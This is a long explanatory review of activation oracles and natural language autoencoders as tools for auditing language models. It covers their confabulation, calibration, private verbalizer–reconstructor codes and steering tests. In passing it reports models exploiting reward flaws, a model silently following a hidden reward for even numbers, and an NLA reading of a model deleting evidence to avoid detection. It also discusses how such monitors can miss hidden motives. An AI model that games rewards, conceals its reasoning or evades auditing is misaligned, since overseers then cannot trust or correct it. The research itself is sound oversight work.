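The papers' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Li and colleagues' verbalizer had been trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions. When Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B on only those questions, it also did poorly on the persona test. Most of the improvement came from adding yes-or-no questions and training on predicting nearby text. Karvonen and colleagues didn't use the wholly invented version of the test, so their oracles never had to produce a word like "Zephyrball".

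The tests also differ in how likely the fact is to be in the activation. A taboo model is trained to give hints about its word whenever someone asks, so it is likely to retrieve the word at once. A persona model can process "My name is Maria Silva" without retrieving her favourite board game. The persona models' accuracy also depended on the question format. They answered over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%.

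The Llama and Qwen oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the models they were reading. This is privileged information by the usual definition.

Together, the two papers suggest that a well-trained oracle can read some knowledge from the target that it lacks itself, but that it fills in much of the rest from its own associations. At 14% accuracy, about six in seven answers are wrong, and an auditor who doesn't already know the truth can't tell which ones because they all look plausible.

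### Questions that supply part of the answer

Oracles can also take content from the question. Li and colleagues gave their trained verbalizer activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and asked for the official currency. When the question added "I think" and suggested the forint, the verbalizer still correctly answered the New Zealand dollar. When the question insisted that the currency must be the shekel, the verbalizer answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". Neutral rewordings usually made less difference, but one cut performance by as much as 60% on questions about where a food comes from.

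Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same weakness when they turned their verbalizers into question-answering oracles. Simple rewordings of the questions moved the scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. One version of a question asked why the assistant had given its answer. Another already contained an explanation, because it asked whether the assistant had answered that way out of ethical concern. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle's answer included a made-up story about users choosing the name "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable.

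Bayes' rule supports their preference for unprompted NLA text. Suppose an oracle is asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, and it answers yes in 90% of cases where the model thinks this and 45% of cases where it doesn't. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If an NLA mentions Russian in just 30% of the cases where the model thinks this and 1% of the others, a mention has a ratio of 30. The mention is therefore much stronger evidence than the oracle's yes, even though the NLA misses more cases.

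A verbalizer that is given no question can still draw on its own knowledge. The model that had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring system was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. The NLA sometimes named the study, although its training text never mentioned it. But the researchers had started the NLA from that same model, so its weights already contained information about the study.

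An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned may not care where the NLA got this, because the target also learned anything the copy learned before NLA training. The source matters much more if the auditor claims that the model was thinking about the study while writing a recipe. The motive was missing from the text decoded from a later layer, which would be surprising if the verbalizer were just repeating what was in its weights. This is some evidence that the activations contributed. Starting the NLA from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this more directly.

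### What users found, and what retraining fixed

Researchers who tested the released oracles on safety-related tasks encountered the shared-knowledge problem. Qwen models have learned about subjects that the Chinese government censors, but often refuse to discuss them or give false answers. When the researchers asked an oracle whether the target was hiding information about organ harvesting, it answered yes. But the oracle was a modified Qwen and had learned the same facts. It revealed censored information even more readily when it received no activations, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship.

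In another of their tests, about half of the oracle's answers were too vague to check. When they asked it to predict a sum before the target had written it, the oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even when the correct answer was −8,369. They also had it read identical phrases from reasoning about complete problems and reasoning about problems missing a key measurement. It gave the same verdict for both in 53 of 54 cases.

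Bauer and colleagues built their benchmark, AObench, around these complaints. One test uses activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ, as they should if it is reading more than the tokens themselves. Their retrained oracle improved substantially on this test, and its answers became more specific. Bauer and colleagues still say that oracles "hallucinate frequently", and that in many settings a user could learn as much from the target's written reasoning.

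They also found that some of the earlier failures were partly failures of measurement. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to almost any yes-or-no question. On a test of whether the target was telling users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle's written answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But its probabilities contained information that those answers didn't show. It tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and ranking the cases by that probability gave an AUROC of 0.83.

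### Can an oracle's confidence be trusted?

An auditor could ignore most invented answers if the oracle gave a reliable measure of confidence. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared several confidence measures on four oracles, using 20 taboo models for each oracle and 6,000 trials per measure.

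Asking the oracles to rate their confidence as a number was useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" essentially every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

Repeated sampling worked much better. The researchers asked the same question 20 times with some randomness and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If 15 of the 20 answers were "blue", the confidence was 75%. The table compares this with forced choice, in which the oracle assigns a probability to each of the 20 possible words. The AUROC columns show how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

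| Oracle | Accuracy, repeated sampling | Accuracy, forced choice | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, repeated sampling | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Agreement between samples therefore ranks answers well but is only roughly calibrated. At the standard amount of randomness, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B to 18 for Gemma-2-9B. More randomness reduced the Gemma gap to 5 points, but the best setting differs between oracles. Five secret words with known answers were enough to find a good setting. An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such examples and no list of candidates for a forced choice.

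Filtering by agreement also discards most of the answers. In a similar test, Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy from 47% to 94% by keeping only answers on which at least 80% of samples agreed, but only 19% of the cases remained.

A more basic problem is that samples can agree because they share a bias. An oracle that answers "12" to every sum would be perfectly consistent. In the taboo test, wrong answers were mostly generic words such as "secret" or "password", and the samples usually agreed on them less than on right answers. This pattern may not hold where the verbalizer has a strong prior, as it does for the nationality of someone called Mohammad Aziz. Agreement measures how consistently the verbalizer gives an answer, but only a comparison between targets can show whether that answer depends on the activations.

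### Two targets that differ on one fact

Torrielli and colleagues' test comes close to such a comparison. Each oracle read 20 copies of the same model that differed only in their secret word. The activations came from prompts such as "Hint me", before the target had replied. The text was therefore the same for every word, and an oracle without activations could have been right only 5% of the time. In forced choice, the oracles were right 53 to 65% of the time, so they must have read the word from the activations.

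Li and colleagues made a similar comparison using an untrained Llama as the verbalizer. They gave it activations from an ordinary Llama and from the target that had learned the shuffled facts. It produced the shuffled facts 1 to 3% of the time for both targets, so its output reflected essentially none of the difference between them.

The same design could settle whether a verbalizer reads a particular kind of knowledge:

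1. Make two copies of one model. Teach the first that Maria Silva's favourite sport is hockey and the second that it is rugby. For another person, teach the first copy rugby and the second hockey, in case the training made one sport more prominent overall.
2. Check that each copy answers correctly when asked in several ways, and use a probe to check that the fact is present in the activations to be decoded.
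3. Start the verbalizer from the original model, before either copy learned the facts.
4. Give both copies the same prompt, decode the same token, and ask the verbalizer the same neutral question.

If the verbalizer outputs "hockey" for 60% of both copies' activations, its answer comes from the name, the question or its own biases. If the rate for the second copy is only 35%, the 25-point difference comes from what the copies learned. If the probe finds the fact but the verbalizer's answers don't differ between the copies, the verbalizer has failed to decode it.

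Researchers could test claims about evaluation awareness in the same way. They could invent a software tool, then train one copy of a model on documents saying that only AI evaluators use it and another copy on documents saying that only hospitals do. They would then give both copies the same request mentioning the tool. A verbalizer trained on neither set of documents should report more often that the first copy suspects a test. If it reported this equally often for both copies, even though the copies gave different answers when asked who uses the tool, its text would not be evidence of what either copy suspected.

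## What accurate reconstruction shows about an explanation

Training two copies of a model for every claim in an explanation would take far too long for most audits. With a natural language autoencoder, an auditor can instead measure how closely the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the text, which is much faster. This check needs no labels or second target, and it gives every explanation a score.

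This score is worth taking seriously because the reconstructor doesn't receive the activation. Anything it recovers beyond the average activation must come from the text. If a verbalizer ignored its input and wrote plausible text from its language prior, the reconstructor could do no better than return the average, and the FVE would be 0. Finished NLAs score far higher, so they don't share the problem of the EEG decoders that did as well on noise as on brain recordings. False statements should also tend to make the reconstruction less accurate, so one might expect training to remove them.

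Text can carry information without describing anything. If there were only 1,000 activations, a verbalizer could number them, and a reconstructor that had learned the numbering would rebuild activation 417 perfectly from the text "417". That number clearly wouldn't describe what the model was thinking, but an NLA's text is much easier to mistake for a description because it reads like one.

### Identifying a state without describing what it does

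*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* turns this gap into a general objection. Šekrst and Geld's argument has roughly five steps:

1. NLA training rewards an explanation for helping the reconstructor rebuild the activation.
2. To do that, the explanation only has to pick out which activation it is.
3. A sentence can pick out an activation while saying nothing, or something false, about what the activation does in the model.
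4. So explanations that differ only in what they say about the activation's role can get the same score.
5. A good score is therefore no evidence that the explanation is right about that role.

Their example is an activation that occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The first half of the explanation mentions those words, and the second half describes what the model is doing. The table shows three versions of the second half, in the extreme case where the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first half alone.

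| Second half of the explanation | Truth | Reconstruction score | What it predicts if researchers change the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is deciding to soften bad news | True | Same | The model softens bad news more or less, which it does |
| None | Says nothing | Same | Nothing |
| The model is estimating the reader's social class | False | Same | The model treats readers of different classes differently, which it doesn't |

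Researchers could tell the three apart by changing the activation and watching the model's behaviour, but not from the scores. Šekrst and Geld accept that in practice the second half would usually shift the reconstruction a little. The verbalizer would then get credit for the direction of the shift, and it would get the same credit for a false clause that shifted the reconstruction the same way.

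Two true descriptions can also differ in what they explain. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas represents Texas before answering "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model arrived at Texas.

The third step is the most open to dispute, because how often it applies depends on the data. Suppose "unfortunately" sometimes precedes a gentle refusal and sometimes a sarcastic one, and the activations differ accordingly. Then mentioning the word isn't enough to identify the activation, and a verbalizer that also names the right intention will score better. So reconstruction rewards describing a model's purpose correctly, provided that the purpose affects the activation in a way that can't be predicted from the rest of the explanation. This defence seems weak for evaluation awareness. Staged-looking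 prompts and suspicions of a test probably occur together most of the time, so a verbalizer could mention a suspicion whenever it detected a staged-looking prompt and lose very little reconstruction accuracy.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a simpler version of the objection on one released NLA, using facts about the conversation instead of the model's purposes. The test used the reconstructor to convert competing accounts into activations and measured which came closest to the real activation. The true account's reconstruction was closer in all 320 comparisons with accounts of activations from other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with fluent accounts that differed from the true one in a single false claim.

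That second result comes from 35 cases, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is consistent with guessing. Denamganaï also used the verbalizer's explanation as the true account. If that explanation contained false details, some of the comparisons were between two false accounts, and a result near 50% would be less surprising. A human auditor would still be worse off than the reconstructor in this test, because the auditor can't compare an account with the real activation.

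### How many of the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the NLA's claims about that text. According to later researchers, 64% of claims about the general theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about other details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

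The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over training. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find several signs that help to separate reliable claims from unreliable ones, or that count in favour of the method as a whole:

- Claims that recur in the explanations of nearby tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers rely on this in practice, though a verbalizer's biases can recur as well.
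- Deleting a true claim from an explanation damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The trend is noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.
- The explanations mostly agree with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the same activation. These features tend to be broad concepts, so they can support a theme but not a detail.
- Paraphrasing an explanation, reordering its snippets or translating it into French costs little FVE. This suggests that the reconstructor relies on the meaning of the text and not on peculiarities of wording.

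Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion result differently. Deleting a false claim related to the text damaged reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated false claim. They argue that if the reconstructor responded to truth, deleting any false claim would have the same effect. A simpler explanation is that it responds to how close a claim is to the right region, and that true claims are closest on average. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the result is not evidence about claims concerning the model's reasoning.

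A toy example shows why training may not remove false details from an explanation. Suppose a text mentions one of three equally common universities, which the target represents as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The verbalizer can detect that a university is mentioned but not which one, so it names one at random. A reconstructor that treated the name as correct would make a squared error of 2 whenever the name was wrong. But the reconstructor is trained on the verbalizer's output, in which the names carry no information about the target, so it learns to return the average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), for an error of about 0.67 every time. The error would be the same if the explanation said only "a university", so dropping the invented name would not improve the verbalizer's score.

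Confabulation is worse in NLAs for small open models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to divide explanations into assertions and check each one against the source text. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of assertions were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation from an NLA for a Qwen model contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

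All three names are wrong, but they show that the text was giving someone's real name, and two of the surnames resemble the right one. The explanations were useful in this indirect way. Another language model, given an explanation from one of the released NLAs and ten possible continuations of the source text, picked the right continuation at least 96% of the time.

Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs of their own using Anthropic's method. Unlike Anthropic, they found that the explanations became less truthful as reconstruction improved, with unsupported content rising by up to 11 percentage points. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and an index of confabulation, but half of that index counts writing defects such as repetition and unfinished sentences. Nobody has explained why the rate of unsupported content stayed flat for Claude. The models, judges and training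 details all differed between the two studies.

These rates measure whether a claim is true of the text, which can differ from whether it is true of the activation. If a model predicts that a quotation will come next, an explanation that mentions one may count as unsupported even though it describes the activation correctly. Such cases could account for some of the errors, but probably not for the three different names given to one singer.

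### An NLA that learned to write falsehoods

One study that Lek and colleagues cite tested directly whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. The researchers used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start. For one NLA, they told Claude to identify the most important features of a passage and then write related statements that were entirely false.

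One passage advertised a workshop in Amsterdam on a Latin American textile art and broke off after the word "wheat". Claude wrote that the art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages and invented a list of required materials, but it correctly gave the last word as "wheat".

The researchers then trained this NLA and a normal one with reinforcement learning. For 1,000 new passages, they had Claude Opus 4.8 judge how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

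| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The normal NLA was about eleven times as likely to make a true claim, but its FVE was only 0.02 higher, so reconstruction barely distinguishes the two. Reinforcement learning made the false NLA slightly more truthful and the normal one much less truthful. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, and both NLAs were much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. Yet the Opus NLA had a lower FVE than either, at 0.61, so FVE is also a poor guide to accuracy when comparing NLAs for different models.

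The researchers suggest two reasons why reconstruction could work so well from false text. The first is that it relies mostly on a few true fragments, above all the identity of the last token, which Claude usually got right even when told to lie. *some observations about nla explanations* supports this with an experiment on the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B. The NLA's explanations nearly always describe the kind of document, then quote some of the context, then discuss the final token. Deleting the last part increased the reconstruction error far more than deleting the other two together. The post also found that whole words were easier to reconstruct than spaces and punctuation, which makes sense if the token itself supplies much of the information.

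Two other experiments fit this explanation. In the false warm start study, another NLA, trained on only the last paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, reached an FVE of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing used no verbalizer. They trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it reached 0.64 on new documents. An NLA can therefore get most of the way to a typical score by quoting a few words. The rest of its text, where an auditor would look for a motive or a suspicion, affects the score much less.

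The last part may not always matter most. *nla thought anchors* studied activations from models working towards an answer and found that the first sentence had the largest effect on reconstruction. It also found that sentences that helped to reveal the model's answer were associated with lower reconstruction error, which is more encouraging for auditors. The Claude NLAs write four or five snippets instead of three parts, and nobody has published the same deletion test for them.

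The second proposed reason is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. Claude's invented history of the textile workshop was still about a craft tradition. If Claude tends to produce similar falsehoods for similar texts, the reconstructor can learn to infer the topic from the falsehood. Both reasons could be true.

#### The Carthage test

The same researchers also found evidence that reconstruction training removes some kinds of nonsense. They added the irrelevant sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start, and the verbalizer learned to add it to every explanation. The sentence disappeared completely after fewer than 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning.

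They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its descriptions so thoroughly that it would be hard to remove. For instance, Claude compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 rounds, 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds 0.6% did. At the end, two of 1,000 explanations mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it.

This is reassuring about the warm start, whose influence could otherwise persist through the KL penalty. Explanations could be at most 150 tokens long, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. But a remark that varies with the text, such as a mention of suspicion whenever the prompt looks like a test, can help the reconstructor and so remain even if it is false.

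### Private codes

The false warm start trained the verbalizer to write false explanations and the reconstructor to recover activations from them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that the two can also learn to do this without such a start.

To measure which statements mattered, Dingeto changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The score was based on the cosine similarity between the reconstruction ĥ and the activation h:

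score = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The score is 0 (chance) when reconstructions are only as similar to the right activations as they are, on average, to the wrong ones, and 1 when they match the right activations perfectly in direction. Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84. But changing a specific claim in its explanations noticeably lowered the score for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This figure ranged from 1.6% to 4.2% depending on the threshold for a noticeable drop.

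The 2% is a lower bound because the method misses many claims that matter. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a related test detected it only 28% of the time. If the main test were equally insensitive, the true share would be nearer 8%. The method can also miss an important claim that is repeated, because changing one mention leaves the others in place.

The score kept 89% of its value after a paraphrase but only 4% after Dingeto masked the content words. So this NLA seems to convey the gist of a text in ordinary English and to fill in specifics that hardly affect the score. One possible reason is that the activations didn't contain many of the specific facts. Linear probes also recovered the gist from these activations much more accurately than the specific facts.

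Private codes appeared in a different setting when Dingeto trained small models from scratch on stories built from a template, and then trained an NLA for each model. Because the stories followed a template, every correct detail was known. The table shows one explanation, which scored 0.94. The activation came from a point before the story mentioned the activity or the thing found, so the activation could not contain either.

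| Detail | Story | Explanation | Fall in score when the word was changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object carried | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggling | painting | 0.14 |
| Thing found | bead | shell | 0.00 |

Three wrong words affected the reconstruction, and the one correct word barely did. Training can produce such a code without anyone designing it. If the verbalizer happens to write "mirror" for many stories about a compass, the reconstructor learns to produce compass activations from "mirror". Writing "mirror" then scores well, so the verbalizer does it more often. Dingeto found codes of this kind in all five runs of the standard training.

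Dingeto tested whether the codes were private by giving the same explanations to a second reconstructor that had no prior exposure to this verbalizer's output. The share of coded words that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected the score, which they would not have done if the second reconstructor were simply worse.

It isn't clear whether larger NLAs have codes. Anthropic found little sign of them, and when Denamganaï had an unrelated model rewrite explanations without changing their meaning, reconstruction accuracy fell only slightly. But these tests mainly detect codes that depend on exact wording. If a reconstructor had learned to associate mirrors with compasses, it could still rebuild the right activation after a paraphrase changed "mirror" to "looking glass". A better test for codes like this is to swap in a reconstructor that was trained independently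 on true descriptions.

### Longer training can make the text less useful

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLAs for Opus 4.6 and two smaller Claude models became more informative as their FVE rose, although their writing got worse. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs for 500 rounds each and found that not all the gains last. Results on all their tests improved sharply in the first 100 rounds, then diverged while the reconstruction reward kept rising.

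For most of the training, the NLA kept getting better at naming the secret words of taboo models and the concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. With further training, it got worse at estimating when a passage of old prose was written. A judge also found that its text became less likely to name a plausible method, such as a particular theorem, for maths problems that Qwen3-8B had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

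Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the missing information is still in the activations but contributes little to reconstruction. An explanation has a limited length, so quoting the prompt leaves less room for a clue about the model's method. If the quotation reduces the error more than the clue does, training will favour it, even though the auditor has already read the prompt. Developers who want an NLA for auditing therefore need to use tests of auditing to decide when to stop training, because they would keep going if they relied on the FVE.

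### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to reward true statements, as Bazzani and Mossing did for the last 50 rounds of training. Keeping the reward that brief largely prevented explanations from becoming vague, and their vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. But in Šekrst and Geld's terms, a judge reading the prompt can correct only the part of an explanation that identifies the activation.

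Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task itself. A standard reconstructor has to make a single guess, which means that some true statements earn nothing. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. "It is horizontal" eliminates half of the possibilities, but left and right average to zero. For activations of length 1, the smallest expected error is

2 − 2 × (length of the average remaining activation)

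and this is 2 with or without the statement. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the copy lies somewhere between right and up, "horizontal" settles the matter, and the verbalizer gets credit for it.

With Gemma-3-12B as the target, 61% of Flow-NLA's assertions were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% for a standard NLA trained by the same researchers. Results for the two other models also improved, and the explanations were about as useful as the standard NLA's. This is progress, but most of the assertions were still unsupported or contradicted.

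Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. During the target's training, small linear classifiers predict chosen facts from its activations, and the training adjusts the target to make those predictions accurate. In the story models, new NLAs then reported the chosen details correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text, 44% of the words the verbalizer reported were correct, compared with 6% without the extra training. The extra training had a negligible effect on the model's ordinary performance with 64 chosen words but noticeably worsened it with 512.

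Most of the benefit on Pythia disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, so developers would have to keep using them during any further training. They would also need correct labels for the chosen facts, and nobody has labels for whether a model suspects it is being tested. Even with those labels, the method only ensures that information is stored in a readable form, and Dingeto found that changing the stored information had almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

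Fraser-Taliente and colleagues more modestly recommend using NLA text only to form hypotheses, then checking those hypotheses by other means. In one of their cases, a tool they had rigged returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on that. A separate method, which traces the internal features that contributed to an output, confirmed this claim about what the model was doing.

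Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works where auditors need it least. Auditors can check a hypothesis about arithmetic or faulty training data, but there may be no independent record for checking one about a hidden motive or an unspoken suspicion. Such a hypothesis can remain untested indefinitely while its fluent wording makes it sound like a finding.

The critiques of neural decoding would let people keep using NLAs for exploration, on stricter terms. Explanations should separate the content that identifies an activation from any claim about its purpose, and should come with the known rate of false claims. That rate should serve as a minimum estimate of error for claims that nobody can check, although the two kinds of claim may not be false equally often. A claim about purpose should also pass a test that could have refuted it before it goes into an audit's findings. Under these rules,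 the NLA text that described Claude Mythos Preview as deleting evidence to avoid detection would remain a hypothesis until researchers had changed the relevant part of the activation and seen the behaviour change as predicted.

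## What changing the activations adds to decoding them

Decoding shows only that a signal is correlated with what it predicts, not whether changing the signal would change the outcome. For example, a decoder could predict rain from a falling barometer, or a room's temperature from its thermostat setting. Turning the thermostat's dial will change the temperature, but pushing the barometer's needle won't bring on rain.

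Changing a model's activations can help distinguish correct explanations of them from wrong ones. If an explanation correctly describes what an activation does in the model, altering that activation should change the model's behaviour as the explanation predicts. If the explanation is wrong, the prediction will usually fail. Reconstruction scores don't provide this test.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

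Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) provide the usual template for such a test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

The researchers trained a replacement model, which imitates Haiku using 30 million features that often have a recognisable meaning. From it they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. In the graph, "Dallas" features strengthened "Texas" features, "capital" features strengthened features for saying a capital, and both routes led to "Austin". But the graph describes the replacement model, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening in Haiku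 itself:

- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for saying a capital largely alone. Haiku then named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital and left "Texas" largely alone.
- Suppressing the features for saying a capital made Haiku complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.
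- Suppressing "Texas" and activating "California" features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, made Haiku answer "Sacramento".

The last result is the most convincing. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but very few would make it answer "Sacramento", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The researchers had also labeled the features before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

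Haiku used a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the two-step route. When the researchers swapped in places that were not US states, they sometimes had to make the new features unusually strong. They say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and each graph takes considerable work.

### From an edited explanation to a steering vector

An NLA makes this kind of test much cheaper, because its reconstructor can turn any text into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it on a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the NLA's text kept mentioning a rabbit. This suggested that Claude had already planned the rhyme. They tested the idea in four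 steps:

1. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. The reconstructor converted the original and edited texts into two estimated activations.
3. They subtracted the first estimate from the second, which gave a difference Δ.
4. They rescaled Δ and added it to the real activation h, at the line break only and at the layer that the NLA was trained on.

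The last step is

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. For example, let h be (3, 4), which has length 5. If the reconstructor returns (2, 4) for the original text and (2, 1) for the edited one, then Δ is (0, −3). With α at 0.5, the added vector has length 2.5 and the result is (3, 1.5). The reconstructor got the first number wrong, returning 2 instead of 3, but it made the same mistake both times and the subtraction removed it.

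At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers put the success rate at about half. Some other completions were incoherent, such as one that compared the hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

They also tried replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, but this didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. Denamganaï's measurements on one released NLA suggest a possible reason. Changing one token of an explanation turned the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was 22 degrees away from the real activation, so replacing the activation introduces an error much larger than the edit. The choice of layer also matters. On Haiku 3.5, replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located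 the planning.

The explanation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited wrongly attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to the prompt. This error was in both the original and edited versions, so it should have had little effect on Δ. A successful edit therefore supports only the part of the explanation that the researchers changed.

Even for that part, the rhyme is weak evidence, because the edited text contains the word "mouse". The vector may simply make Claude more likely to say "mouse", whether or not it had planned anything. Lindsey and colleagues found better evidence of planning in Haiku 3.5, using features instead of edited text. Swapping the planned word worked only at the line break. It also changed the rest of the line so that the new ending made sense. In a poem about moonlight, replacing the planned word with "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across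 25 poems, the line ended with the substituted word 70% of the time.

### From "rewarded" to "penalized"

The second edit avoids the problem with "mouse". A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Claude always gave an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. According to the NLA's text, even numbers were rewarded and Claude was considering both odd and even answers.

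Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation of one token, the bracket that closes the line of code. They averaged the resulting differences over five explanations and added the average only at that token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and every answer was still a number.

This is stronger evidence because the edit doesn't specify the new answer. There is no obvious reason why a vector that only promoted the word "penalized" would make Claude produce 37 instead of 42. For the edit to change the answer this way, Claude has to combine the altered information about the reward with the choice it is making. We would expect this if the explanation had correctly described what Claude was taking into account.

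The researchers also added random vectors, which increased odd answers less. They needed this control because Claude's preference for even numbers was fragile, and any disturbance at that token might have upset it. The comparison shows that the vector's direction mattered, not just its size. But a random vector is a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost at right angles to any particular direction the model uses, so it will rarely affect the information about the reward.

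The edit could have worked in a simpler way, by erasing the information that even numbers were rewarded without making Claude treat them as penalized. Claude gives odd numbers when there is no reward, because the user asked for one. A better control would have the user ask for any whole number. If Claude now treats even numbers as penalized, it should mostly choose odd ones. If the edit only erased the reward, Claude should give the same mix of odd and even numbers as it does when there is no reward.

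The result is also fragile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that small changes to the prompt affect whether Claude gives even numbers in the first place, and that the set-up doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

### What a successful edit leaves open

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker interpretation of the reward edit. The vector carries the content of the new text, so Claude may respond to it as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. In that case, the edit gave Claude new information, and its success reveals little about what Claude represented before the edit.

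*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shows that edits can do this in a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B. Vitenko trained an NLA for the model and decoded activations at paragraph breaks in its written reasoning. Vitenko then kept most of each explanation but replaced its prediction of what would come next. One replacement predicted a doubt ("Wait, let me double-check that"), and the other predicted that the working would continue. The table shows how often the model's next paragraph began by expressing doubt.

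| Added at the paragraph break | Where the model had originally carried on | Where the model had originally written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Vector from the doubt edit | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Vector from the continue edit | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit pushed the model in the direction its text described, and the random vector did not. Comparing the two edits is a better control than using a random vector alone, because they had the same form but opposite effects. But in the first column, the model had not been about to express doubt, so the edit quadrupled the rate by adding something that probably wasn't already in the activation. Vitenko also didn't test hand-written texts without the NLA's explanation, and acknowledges that the results don't show the explanation was needed. The reconstructor may be good at turning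 English into useful vectors even where the verbalizer has misread the activation.

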